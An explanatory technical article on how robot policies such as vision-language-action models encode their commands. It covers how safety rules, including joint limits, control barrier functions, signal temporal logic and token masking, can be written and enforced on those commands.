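# Action representations and the limits they can place on robot policies

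## What does a robot policy output, and how does it become motion?

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, into commands for its joints and grippers. For a long time, engineers wrote such functions by hand. In a learned policy, a neural network learns the function from data, mostly recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. The largest learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and further training on robot recordings teaches it to output commands. VLAs are turning into products. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), outside developers can fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on their own robots through a hosted gateway. A month later, Google DeepMind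 introduced a VLA that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described as the company's most capable.

Robot policies output commands in different forms, called action representations. Some policies pick symbols from a fixed list. Others compute real numbers, often by starting from random noise and refining it into a movement. Researchers have mostly chosen between these forms for speed, precision and ease of training, but the choice can also affect safety. A rule that forbids a motion has to be applied somewhere in the system, and a policy that picks symbols offers different places to apply it than one that refines noise.

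A robot policy outputs a command, and the robot's controller, its motors and anything it bumps into determine the resulting motion. Restrictions on the policy's output apply to the command, but any injury would come from the motion.

### From the camera image to the motor

*π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, documents nearly the whole path from a model's inputs to a robot's motion. For a robot with two six-joint arms that has to peel vegetables, the model receives 448-by-448-pixel images from up to four cameras, with up to six earlier frames per camera at one-second intervals. It also receives the measured joint angles and a text prompt that gives the task, the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"), a desired speed and quality, and a control mode. A backbone of 4 billion parameters, which began as Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model, turns these inputs into internal features. The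 last part of the model, its action head, turns the features into commands. Here the head is a separate network of 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", which produces the next 50 commands together.

The numbers that leave an action head are usually not yet in radians or metres. Training tends to go better on rescaled actions, so that a fingertip moving by millimetres and a shoulder swinging through a right angle carry similar weight. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), for instance, describes scaling by quantiles of the training data, which keeps a few extreme recordings from stretching the scale. A typical version maps a low quantile $q_{lo}$ to −1 and a high quantile $q_{hi}$ to +1, and at run time the software undoes it:

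$$a = q_{lo} + \frac{x+1}{2}\,(q_{hi}-q_{lo})$$

If a joint's quantiles are −0.5 and 1.5 radians, an output of 0 means 0.5 radians and an output of 1.2 means 1.7 radians, which is outside the quantile range. So a limit in physical units has to be converted before it can be applied to the raw output. The quantiles are also safety-relevant, because replacing them changes every command even if the network stays the same.

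The control mode determines what the rescaled numbers mean. In π0.7, a short text identifier in the prompt selects the mode. In joint mode, the numbers are targets for the joints. In end-effector mode, they describe the gripper's target position and orientation, and a numerical inverse-kinematics routine then searches for joint angles that would achieve them. The same number in the same slot can therefore mean different things in the two modes, so a rule about commands has to specify the mode it applies to.

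Last comes the low-level controller. The π0.7 robots use a simple proportional-derivative (PD) controller. In its textbook form it computes a motor torque from the gap between the target angle $q^\star$ and the measured angle $q$, less a damping term that grows with the joint's speed:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^\star - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

The motor drive supplies the current for that torque, and the arm moves. New commands arrive 50 times a second on most of the π0.7 robots and 20 times a second on the UR5e, a heavier arm.

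The PD formula shows why a robot's motion can differ from the command. If a tabletop stops the hand before it reaches its target, the position error remains and the motor keeps pushing. With a gain $K_p$ of 100 newton-metres per radian (a figure chosen only for illustration), a target 0.1 radians inside the table produces a steady torque of 10 newton-metres at that joint, which presses the hand against the table. In free air, the same position command would have produced a small, harmless swing.

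### Joints, grippers, torques, and "from where?"

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible meanings of a command along two axes, one of which is spatial. The lowest level on the spatial axis is torques or motor currents, which govern the robot's physics directly. Designers rarely have a manipulation policy output these, because the problem becomes high-dimensional and learning takes too much data. The next level up is joint positions, followed by the pose of the end effector, meaning the gripper or tool. Kinematics links joint positions to end-effector poses, so either can describe the same reach. Poses line up well with what a camera sees, but they depend on inverse kinematics, which becomes numerically unstable in certain arm configurations. Joint positions avoid that step, but the network then has to learn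 the arm's geometry.

Joint limits are easiest to write as rules on joint commands, and no-go regions for the gripper are easiest to write as rules on poses. But a gripper pose leaves the elbow's position mostly unspecified, and the inverse-kinematics routine determines it after the policy has output the pose.

The other axis is temporal. An absolute command specifies a target, such as "joint three to 0.8 radians". A relative or *delta* command specifies a change from a starting point, such as "joint three by +0.02 radians". When the policy outputs a chunk, which is a sequence of future commands, each change can be measured from the previous command (step-wise) or from the robot's state at the start of the chunk (chunk-wise). Feng and colleagues proved that if the prediction error over a chunk of $k$ commands has size at most $\delta$, the error after decoding can reach about $(2k+1)\delta/\pi$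 in the step-wise form, but stays at most $\delta$ in the chunk-wise and absolute forms. For a chunk of 50 commands, the step-wise worst case is roughly 32 times as large.

Their experiments, which included more than 13,000 runs on real robots and over 500 trained models, are consistent with the theory. Chunk-wise deltas outperformed step-wise ones by more than 10% on average across three single-arm tasks. Deltas also outperformed absolute commands. On the same arm, they raised the average progress score from 69.0 to 89.6 for a regression policy with end-effector commands, and from 85.0 to 95.9 for a flow-matching policy with joint commands.

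The choice between absolute and delta joint commands involves a tradeoff between ease of learning and ease of writing rules. Checking a position limit on an absolute command takes a single comparison. Checking the same limit on a delta command also requires the reference position, and an error in that reference shifts the limit too.

The advantage of deltas does not hold everywhere either. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a study of dexterous manipulation, tested controllers that add each increment to the previous target:

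$$q^\star_t = q^\star_{t-1} + a_t$$

The software then clips $q^\star_t$ to the joint limits. These versions did about as well as absolute commands under one training protocol, SimToolReal, but much worse under another, DeXtreme. Because each increment is added to the previous *target* rather than the measured angle, a blocked finger's target keeps moving while the finger stays still. Under a PD controller, the finger then pushes harder with every step until the target reaches the joint limit, even if each increment is tiny.

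Researchers also disagree about whether policies should output end-effector or joint commands. Feng and colleagues found that end-effector commands worked better for transfer between different robots, while joint commands worked better with ample data and training on one setup. The π0.7 team ran its transfer experiments in joint space after seeing no noticeable gain from end-effector control in earlier models. Anyone writing rules for robot policies will therefore have to handle both kinds of command.

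### How each kind of head produces a command

The oldest route into VLAs borrows the machinery of language models. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces it through RT-1, a robot transformer that predates the use of vision-language models, to RT-2 and OpenVLA. All three cut each dimension of the command into 256 equal bins. RT-2 writes the bin numbers as text, so that a command is literally a string of integers. OpenVLA, an openly released model of 7 billion parameters, reassigns the least-used words in its language model's vocabulary to stand for bins. The network gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $s_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

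$$P(z_k = i \mid z_{<k}, o, \ell) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ is the instruction and $z_{<k}$ are the tokens chosen so far. The software samples a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one, feeds it back into the model, and moves on to the next dimension. It then replaces each bin number with a value inside the bin, usually the midpoint. If a dimension covers −5 to +5 centimetres, each bin is 0.39 millimetres wide, and training cannot make the output finer than that.

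Commands in the simulated benchmark LIBERO have seven dimensions: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Encoding each dimension as a token with 256 possible values allows $256^7$ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. This set is finite, though far too large to inspect one by one, and the outer bins limit the range of every dimension. A sequence of 32 commands takes 224 tokens, which a network with billions of parameters must generate one at a time, so later systems turned to compressed tokenizers such as FAST.

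In direct regression, the head computes the numbers in one pass, without symbols or sampling, so identical inputs give identical commands. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) made this approach popular. It combines an absolute-error loss with a variational autoencoder, a network that uses a compact random variable to account for differences between demonstrations. Plain regression is known to struggle when demonstrations solve the same task in different ways. If half of them pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the answer that minimises squared error is the average of the two, which goes straight into the vase. Absolute error favours the median in each coordinate instead, but that still gives a single answer and cannot represent both routes.

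Diffusion heads were a reply to that problem, and Diffusion Policy is their origin in robot control. During training the software adds random noise to recorded commands, and the network learns to predict the noise. At run time the head starts from pure noise $a^T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and removes it in steps. In the common DDIM sampler, one step first estimates the clean command and then puts back a smaller amount of noise:

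$$\hat a^{0} = \frac{a^t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(a^t,t,o)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad a^{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat a^{0} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(a^t,t,o)$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise, and the fixed schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the signal remains at step $t$. *The Compression Gap* (Shiba, 2026) used a typical configuration with 100 noise levels in training and 10 steps at run time. Depending on the random start, the result may be to the left or right of the vase.

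A flow-matching head gets from noise to command more directly. Training draws a straight line between a noise sample $\varepsilon$ and a recorded chunk $A$, picks a point $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$ somewhere along it, and teaches the network to output the direction of travel, $A - \varepsilon$. The result is a velocity field $v_\theta$. At run time the head follows the field in $N$ short straight moves, a procedure called Euler integration:

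$$A^{\tau + 1/N} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, \ell)$$

π0.7 takes five such moves. Only the action expert runs at each one, because the backbone's features stay the same and the software can store them. The starting noise is the sole source of chance in this rule. There is no table of probabilities anywhere in the process: training an expert of this kind maximises an approximate lower bound on the likelihood of the data, without a closed-form likelihood for any particular chunk. Nothing in the formula bounds the result either. The output can be any list of real numbers, and training merely makes absurd ones unlikely.

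Any of these heads can output a chunk. ACT regresses it, Diffusion Policy denoises it, and a token model generates it as tokens. Predicting a sequence limits the build-up of errors, makes motion smoother and spreads the computation of one network pass over many control steps. The robot seldom executes the whole chunk. In Shiba's LIBERO experiments, the policies predict 32 commands and execute 16. π0.7 predicts 50 and executes 15 or 25, so at 50 commands a second it acts on each prediction for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while the observation behind that prediction gets older. Chunks are also large. A 50-command chunk for two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, contains 700 numbers.

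Continuous heads are currently the most common choice among large general-purpose policies. *Physical AI* classifies most current generalist VLAs as models that attach a smaller flow-matching or diffusion expert to a vision-language backbone. π0, Physical Intelligence's first model, is the template for this design, and *GroundingPI* (September 2026) still follows it. Octo and RDT-1B use diffusion. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, pairs a slower vision-language model with a diffusion transformer that runs at 120 Hz. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, still uses regression and predicts a whole action chunk in one pass.

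How much performance a policy loses by using tokens is less clear than this trend suggests. Shiba tested a tokenizer that compresses each chunk into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, which limits it to about 80 bits per chunk. When he replaced a weak image encoder with a stronger one, Diffusion Policy's success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.6%, while the token policy's rose only from 53.8% to 57.4%. The 80-bit limit could explain the smaller gain, but these are peak scores in simulation, without repeats across random seeds, and the token policy was ahead with the weak encoder and level with the strong one. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization* reports average LIBERO success of 68.7% with 256 bins and 95.5% with FAST in the same policy framework, which suggests that the choice of tokenizer matters more than the use of tokens itself.

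### Trained on tokens, run on flow

Several of the strongest systems use both representations, which complicates any plan to restrict the vocabulary. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between learning and speed. Token models learn quickly and follow instructions well, but π0-FAST, the token version of π0, needs about 750 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to produce one second of motion. This limits it to roughly 1.3 predictions a second, compared with 10 for π0 with its flow-matching expert. The flow version learns more slowly, and gradients (the correction signals of training) from its untrained expert disrupt the backbone, which loses some of its ability to understand language.

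The remedy, knowledge insulation, trains both outputs at once. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens for each chunk, while the expert learns to produce the same chunk by flow matching. The expert uses the backbone's features, but a stop-gradient prevents its training loss from updating the backbone. An attention mask blocks attention between the action tokens and the expert's continuous actions in both directions, so neither output can be copied from the other. At run time, only the expert generates the commands.

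On a table-clearing task, π0-FAST took twice as long as the combined model, and π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The double objective adds about 20% to the compute needed for training, but the faster learning more than makes up for this. The advantage is less clear on DROID, a benchmark with a real robot arm, where the combined model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the combined model reached 85.8%, well below OpenVLA-OFT's 94.5%. π0.7 still uses the recipe.

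In such a model, masking action tokens in the backbone would not change the robot's behaviour, because at run time the controller receives the expert's numbers, which never pass through the backbone's token vocabulary. This matters for safety because the backbone has action tokens, scores and a softmax, which look like a natural place to forbid actions to someone inspecting the model.

CATok, the tokenizer from *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization*, reverses the order. The backbone outputs tokens at run time, and a frozen flow-matching decoder turns them into a continuous chunk. Masking these tokens would change the motion in ways that are hard to predict, because early tokens describe the coarse shape of the whole chunk and later ones refine it. No token stands for "elbow up" or any other single command. Whether a policy uses tokens therefore matters less than whether its motor commands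 are computed from them and whether a person can say what each token does.

### Four tests

Four tests distinguish these representations on safety. The first is how easily someone can specify a forbidden motion in terms of the policy's output. If the policy outputs absolute joint commands, "joint three must stay below 1.2 radians" is a single inequality. If it outputs deltas, the limit also needs a reference position, and if it outputs CATok tokens, the limit can't be expressed directly.

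The action representation also affects how easily software can *mask* commands the rule forbids, meaning give them zero probability and rescale the rest. With bins, the software can set a forbidden bin's score to minus infinity before the softmax. A flow-matching head has no scores to change, so an intervention has to act on the noise, the velocity field or the finished chunk. The options also depend on access, because a customer who receives finished commands from a hosted gateway can check them on arrival but has no access to the sampler.

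It may also be possible to *verify* the policy against the rule, which means proving that no observation within some defined set leads to a forbidden command. A hard mask reduces this to checking the rule and a few lines of code. Without one, the proof has to account for the network's weights, and π0.7 has 5 billion of them. In either case the proof covers only commands, and extending it to motion requires a model of the controller and of whatever the robot might touch.

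The remaining test is how easily someone can *force* a chosen command. Making this easy helps an operator stop the robot, but it also helps an attacker impose other commands. If a vocabulary contains a token for "hold still", an operator can force a stop by masking every other token, and anyone who gains control of the mask can force a different command the same way.

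## How is a forbidden motion written down?

A written rule defines a permitted set, the commands a policy may output in a given state. "Move no faster than half a metre per second" and "never hand over a knife blade first" are both such rules, but the second takes more information to check. Software can check the speed rule with a little arithmetic on the command. To check the knife rule, it has to recognise a knife, find the blade and detect that a handover is under way.

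| The rule refers to | Example | What a checker must know | Usual formal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | No step longer than 1 cm | Nothing but the command | Box or norm bound |
| The robot's state | Stay behind a fence | The measured state and a dynamics model | Control barrier function |
| The scene | Keep 30 cm from any person | Also where people and objects are | Barrier function or logic formula over measured distances |
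| Time | Check the stove before docking | Also what has happened and what is still possible | Signal temporal logic |
| Meaning | Do not hand over the blade first | Also what the objects are and what is going on | Logic formula over recognised objects and events |

### Limits on the command alone

A box bound, $a_{min} \le a \le a_{max}$, limits each number in the command separately. A norm bound limits their combined size. For example, a speed limit on the gripper is the norm bound $\lVert \Delta p \rVert_2 \le v_{max}\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta p$ is the commanded displacement and $\Delta t$ is the time between commands.

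A box of ±1 cm per axis allows faster motion diagonally than along a single axis. At 50 commands a second, the robot can move at up to 0.5 metres per second along one axis. A diagonal step can use the full centimetre on all three axes, which makes it 1.73 cm long and allows 0.87 metres per second.

Neither bound depends on the robot's position, so a hundred permitted steps of 1 cm can move the gripper a metre even if an obstacle is in the way.

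### Fences and barrier functions

A rule about position needs a dynamics model, a prediction of the state that a command will lead to. The standard tool is the control barrier function (CBF), which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define for a robot whose state $x$ changes under a command $u$ as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. An engineer chooses a smooth function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Then $h$ is a CBF if, in every state, some available command satisfies

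$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and zero at zero, so $h$ may shrink quickly deep inside the region, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge. The permitted commands are those that satisfy the inequality. Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that any Lipschitz-continuous controller (roughly, one without sudden jumps) whose commands are always permitted keeps the state in the safe region, if the slope of $h$ is never zero on the edge.

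Policies issue commands in steps, so a discrete version is often handier. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives it as

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

Suppose a fence stands 0.6 metres in front of the robot's base and $h$ is the gripper's distance from the fence. With $\eta = 0.2$, a gripper 10 cm from the fence may move at most 2 cm closer in the next step. At 1 cm, it may move at most 2 mm closer.

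A function is a valid CBF only if, in every state, some available command satisfies the condition. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes a valid CBF from a candidate, which nobody has yet checked in every state. Using distance to the fence as $h$ works for an idealised robot that stops instantly. But an arm that moves towards the fence at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 cm to stop, so at 5 cm from the fence it has no safe command left, although $h$ is still positive. Subtracting the braking distance from $h$ repairs this example. Without such a check, the theorem does not apply, even though the inequality is written the same way.

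### Time, and a geofence in symbols

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. The fence, imposed for the next 30 seconds, becomes

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,\big(0.6 - p_x \ge 0\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the name of the rule. $\mathbf{G}$ is the operator "always" (from "globally"), and the subscript $[0,30]$ is its time window in seconds, counted from now. The expression in brackets is a predicate, a statement that is true or false at each moment. In it, $p_x$ is the gripper's forward distance from the base in metres, 0.6 is the fence's position, and "$\ge 0$" makes the predicate true as long as the gripper has not passed the fence.

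STL's two other main temporal operators are "eventually", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$, which requires $\varphi$ to hold at least once in the window, and "until", $\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2$, which requires $\varphi_2$ to hold at some point in the window and $\varphi_1$ to hold until then. Formulas can also contain "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

STL also scores how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For the fence, this robustness score is the smallest value of the predicate's margin:

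$$\rho(\varphi) = \min_{t \in [0,30]} \big(0.6 - p_x(t)\big)$$

A gripper whose closest approach to the fence is 3 cm scores +0.03, and one that crosses it by 2 cm scores −0.02. "Eventually" and "or" take a maximum, "and" takes a minimum, and "not" flips the sign. If a compound rule combines distances in metres with angles in radians, the minimum depends on the choice of units.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, wrote a richer rule for a simulated household robot that was looking for an alarm clock:

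$$(\neg \text{Charger})\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,150]}\,\text{Stove} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,150]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\text{Charger} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,160]}\neg\text{Bathroom}$$

The robot must not dock at its charger until it has checked the stove. It must begin a stay of ten time steps at the charger within 150 time steps, and it must never enter the bathroom.

Checking this rule requires memory, because two robots in front of the charger can have identical camera images even though only the one that has been to the stove is allowed to dock. It also requires look-ahead. If a robot has to reach a charger within 60 steps, a detour at step 50 doesn't break the rule immediately but can make the deadline impossible to meet. Yüksel and Aksaray point out that a one-step prediction, such as the one in the constrained-decoding method SafeDec, is enough for "never enter" rules but not for deadlines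 or sequences.

### People, objects and blades

Scene rules use the same formulas with a measured distance. The drone-navigation paper *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicate $\lVert s - O \rVert_2 - d_{min} \ge 0$, where $s$ is the robot's position, $O$ is an obstacle's position and $d_{min}$ is the required clearance. This is easy to compute once $O$ is known. Researchers often read $O$ from the simulator, but on a real arm it has to come from cameras, and an error of 5 cm in $O$ can reduce the actual clearance by 5 cm.

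Rules are harder to check when people are moving, because the checker must also predict where they will be. In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that scores STL rules over the next 1.6 seconds. It predicts the robot's movement but evaluates the scene from the current observation, so it treats people as stationary. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres in that time. The system replans ten times a second, which helps, but a clearance rule would still need an allowance for walking speed.

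The knife rule can be put into STL too:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\big(\text{Handover} \Rightarrow b \cdot d \le 0\big)$$

Here $b$ points from the handle to the tip of the blade and $d$ from the gripper to the person's hand, so the formula forbids any handover in which the blade points towards the hand. The geometry fits on one line, but a perception system has to recognise "Handover" and $b$, and if it makes a mistake, the formula constrains the wrong thing, however precise it is. Motion rules also can't prevent some harms, such as a robot handing someone the wrong medicine with a safe motion.

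### The same wall in different coordinates

In Cartesian coordinates, a wall 0.6 metres in front of the robot is the inequality $p_x \le 0.6$. For a flat arm with two half-metre links, the same rule in joint angles is

$$0.5\cos q_1 + 0.5\cos(q_1+q_2) \le 0.6$$

Stretching the arm straight out to the left ($q_1 = 90°$, $q_2 = 0$) satisfies the rule, and so does stretching it to the right ($q_1 = -90°$, $q_2 = 0$). The average of these two postures points straight ahead and puts the hand 40 cm beyond the wall. The permitted set is therefore nonconvex, meaning a straight line between two permitted points can leave it. Many correction methods rely on convexity.

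Forbidden motions are harder to write down for real arms. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes the boundary of the forbidden joint configurations as typically high-dimensional and nonconvex, with no simple closed form. *Growing Convex Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space using Nonlinear Programming* (2023) calls an explicit map of the obstacles in joint space intractable and instead uses forward kinematics, which calculates the positions of the links from the joint angles. Checking whether a single joint command puts the arm into the wall is still easy, even though nobody can write down the whole set of commands that do.

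Gripper poses avoid the trigonometry but don't specify where the rest of the arm is. If the two-link arm puts its hand 60 cm straight ahead, its elbow sits 40 cm to the left or 40 cm to the right, and the arm could hit a lamp on the left only in the first posture. *Task Space Planning with Complementarity Constraint-based Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) therefore calls collision rules on the gripper pose ill-posed.

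With relative commands, the wall rule also needs the current pose. For gripper increments like those in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), it becomes

$$p_x + \Delta p_x \le 0.6$$

Checking an increment against a wall requires the arm's current pose. If the measured pose is a tenth of a second old and the arm is moving at half a metre per second, the wall in the software is 5 cm away from the real one. Speed limits, by contrast, apply directly to increments but require the previous target when the command is absolute. Joint deltas, which gave Feng and colleagues their best single-arm scores, are the least convenient commands for specifying a wall, because a checker must add them to the current joint angles and then use trigonometry to find the arm's position.

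Orientation rules also depend on the encoding. A rule such as "keep the cup upright" is awkward to write in the axis-angle form that many policies output. *Δ Flow Matching* also describes a six-number form that encodes the first two columns of a rotation matrix. If the cup's axis lies along the tool's first axis, one of those numbers is the cosine of the tilt, and a 15-degree limit means keeping it above 0.966. The software must check this limit after converting the six raw outputs into a valid rotation, because before then the number may not be a cosine.

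### Rules that only answer yes or no

A collision checker can often determine whether an arm's joint configuration is allowed even when nobody has a formula for the allowed configurations. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that can access the rule only through such a checker, which returns 1 for an allowed configuration and 0 for a forbidden one.

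Their policy builds a chunk of 20 joint positions in several updates, starting from a permitted configuration close to the robot's current one. Before each update, the software queries the checker at evenly spaced points between the old value and the proposed one. If a query returns 0, the software uses bisection to find approximately where the update crosses the boundary of the permitted region, then cuts the update short just before that point. During training, extra queries on both sides of the crossing give a rough estimate of which way the boundary faces, and the network learns from this estimate to steer along the boundary.

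In a simulated test, an arm had to move one bottle past another. The share of safe steps rose from 78% for the unmodified π0.5 model to 100%, while task success went from 13 to 11 out of 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the boundary estimate in training, success was 8 out of 30. Generating a chunk took 1.35 seconds instead of 0.07. At 20 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second, so the robot would run out of commands before the next chunk was ready.

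The 100% figure also depends on the checker, which had privileged simulator data about every object. This kind of checker tests each posture separately, so two neighbouring postures in a chunk can both pass even if the movement between them clips a thin obstacle.

### What an explicit rule changes

Torshizi and colleagues tested how much it helps to give a robot its rules as formulas. In their system, STeP, a language model turns the instruction into one STL formula, and a conventional planner and controller carry it out. STeP uses a learned network only to propose grasps. The controller's objective rewards a high robustness score. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Constrained, adds rules such as keep-out regions, orderings and deadlines to simulated tabletop tasks, for 49 combinations of task and rule. They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of STeP in which the language model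 writes a cost function instead of STL. The table gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule.

| Rule type | Instances | SmolVLA | Cost function | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23 | 48% | 57% | 26% |
| Logical | 8 | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Temporal | 11 | 91% | 83% | 27% |
| Combined | 7 | 14% | 43% | 14% |
| Overall | 49 | 53% | 55% | 20% |

SmolVLA's 14% violation rate on combined rules is less impressive because it completed none of those tasks, and a robot that achieves little has fewer chances to break a rule. A more informative measure is the share of runs that finished the task without a violation, which was 80% for STeP, 14% for SmolVLA and 20% for the cost-function version.

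The comparison with the cost function is fairer because both systems use the same planner and controller. SmolVLA differs from STeP in almost everything, including access to exact object positions from the simulator. STeP also does less well on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, with 82% success against 97% for π0.5. It still breaks a rule in one run out of five. Robustness is one term in its controller's objective, so the controller can trade it against other terms, and deadlines have little influence until they come within the 1.6-second look-ahead.

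*Logic-VLA* keeps the learned policy and gives it the formula as an additional input. It fine-tunes π0.5 on simulated drone flights that satisfy a given formula, and then on pairs of flights in which only one does. Satisfaction rose from 41–57% to 75–82%, depending on the test set, while success on the original navigation task fell by less than two percentage points. Writing the formula into the text prompt worked less well than using a dedicated encoder (66.5% against 82.0% satisfaction on familiar formulas). Because the formula is only an input, the policy can still output a command that violates it. The remaining failure rate of 18% to 25% would be far too high for a rule against bumping into people.

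### Who writes the rule?

Few robot owners can write STL, so researchers increasingly use language models to write it. The model may produce a valid formula that expresses the wrong rule. For a keep-out zone, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{Zone}$ means that the robot never enters. Changing $\mathbf{G}$ to $\mathbf{F}$ gives $\mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{Zone}$, which is satisfied as soon as the robot is outside the zone once. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that after such a mistake the planner will optimise for the wrong task and every later check will pass.

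Such mistakes are common. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and it got 48% of its translations into temporal logic wrong. Asking several times and looking for agreement was of limited help, because 37.5% of the STL translations on which the samples agreed were still wrong. The instructions are partly to blame, because the benchmark pairs each of 114 sentences with conflicting formulas.

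Their remedy is a filter that withholds doubtful translations. With the risk of accepting a wrong formula capped at 10%, the filter accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. That 10% is a share of all instructions, including those whose translations the filter rejects, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

Newer models do better, at least on simpler logic. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but has no measured quantities or time windows in seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91% of instructions about visiting places and handling objects, 74% of instructions with deeply nested conditions, and 97% of commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude on all three.

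The rover commands came from a small fixed set of patterns, which suggests a practical compromise in which the model chooses from rule templates that an engineer has already checked. STeP similarly restricts its language model to a fixed library of predicates. The model can't invent predicates, but it can still pick the wrong object or time window, and it can't write a rule that needs a predicate outside the library. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a language model drafts the STL, and annotators who know formal methods verify its syntax and meaning. This human check is practical for a fence that stays in place for years, but much less so for an instruction that someone has just spoken to a robot in their kitchen.

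## Can forbidden actions be masked when the policy outputs tokens?

A token policy scores every token in its vocabulary before it picks one, and masking happens between those two steps. The software checks each candidate token against the rule, sets the scores of the forbidden ones to minus infinity, and only then computes probabilities:

$$\tilde s_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } i \in V_k \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde P(i) = \frac{e^{\tilde s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde s_j}}$$

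Here $V_k$ is the set of tokens that the rule allows at position $k$, given the tokens already chosen. Forbidden tokens get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative proportions. If a policy gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20% and the rule forbids the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. Masking requires no retraining, and if $V_k$ is correct, no camera image or instruction can make the policy output a forbidden token.

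The mask has to come before other adjustments to the sampling. *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, restricts its token policies to the ten highest-scoring tokens. If that restriction came first and the mask then removed all ten, the policy would have no tokens left to choose from.

### Valid commands and permitted commands

RT-2 can both answer questions and steer a robot, so its vocabulary contains words and bin numbers. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software lets the model sample only valid action tokens. This ensures that the controller receives a command rather than a sentence, but the model can still output any command.

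Grammar-constrained decoding is a finer version of the same idea. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, have an ordinary vision-language model write robot commands as text, such as

`0|+0.00,+0.60,-0.80,+4.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+15.00|+0.50`

This command marks the task as unfinished and tells the robot to move the gripper 4 cm in the direction (0, 0.6, −0.8), turn it 15 degrees about its own axis, and leave it half open. At each position, the mask allows only tokens that can continue a well-formed command, so the model can't drop a field or add a remark. The mask fixes the order of the fields, the separators, the signs and the number of decimals. The model still chooses the numbers, so the mask allows a step of 9 cm as well as a step of 4 cm.

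This format would suit a safety mask quite well, although Yi and colleagues didn't build one. The software rescales the direction to length one before the robot moves, so a single number sets the length of the step. If the model writes one digit per token, a mask could cap the step at 2.50 cm by allowing only 0, 1 or 2 as the first digit, only 0 to 5 after "2.", and only 0 after "2.5". Keeping the gripper from hitting a wall would not be much harder. The model writes the direction before the distance, so the software could work out how far the gripper may travel that way and mask the digits that would exceed it.

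### A speed limit in 256 bins

Most token policies for robot arms output one number per axis, and enforcing a speed limit on them takes more care. Suppose a policy outputs a gripper displacement ten times a second, with each of three axes divided into 256 bins from −50 to +50 mm. A speed limit of 250 mm per second then allows 25 mm per step.

Each axis has 256 bins, each 0.39 mm wide, and a mask that forbids every bin beyond ±25 mm leaves 128 of them. But if the policy picks the outermost permitted bin on all three axes, the gripper moves 43 mm diagonally, at 430 mm per second. This is the box-versus-norm problem from the previous section, which occurs whenever the mask treats each axis separately. Shrinking the box to ±14.4 mm would make the diagonal safe, but it would also limit the arm to 144 mm per second along any single axis.

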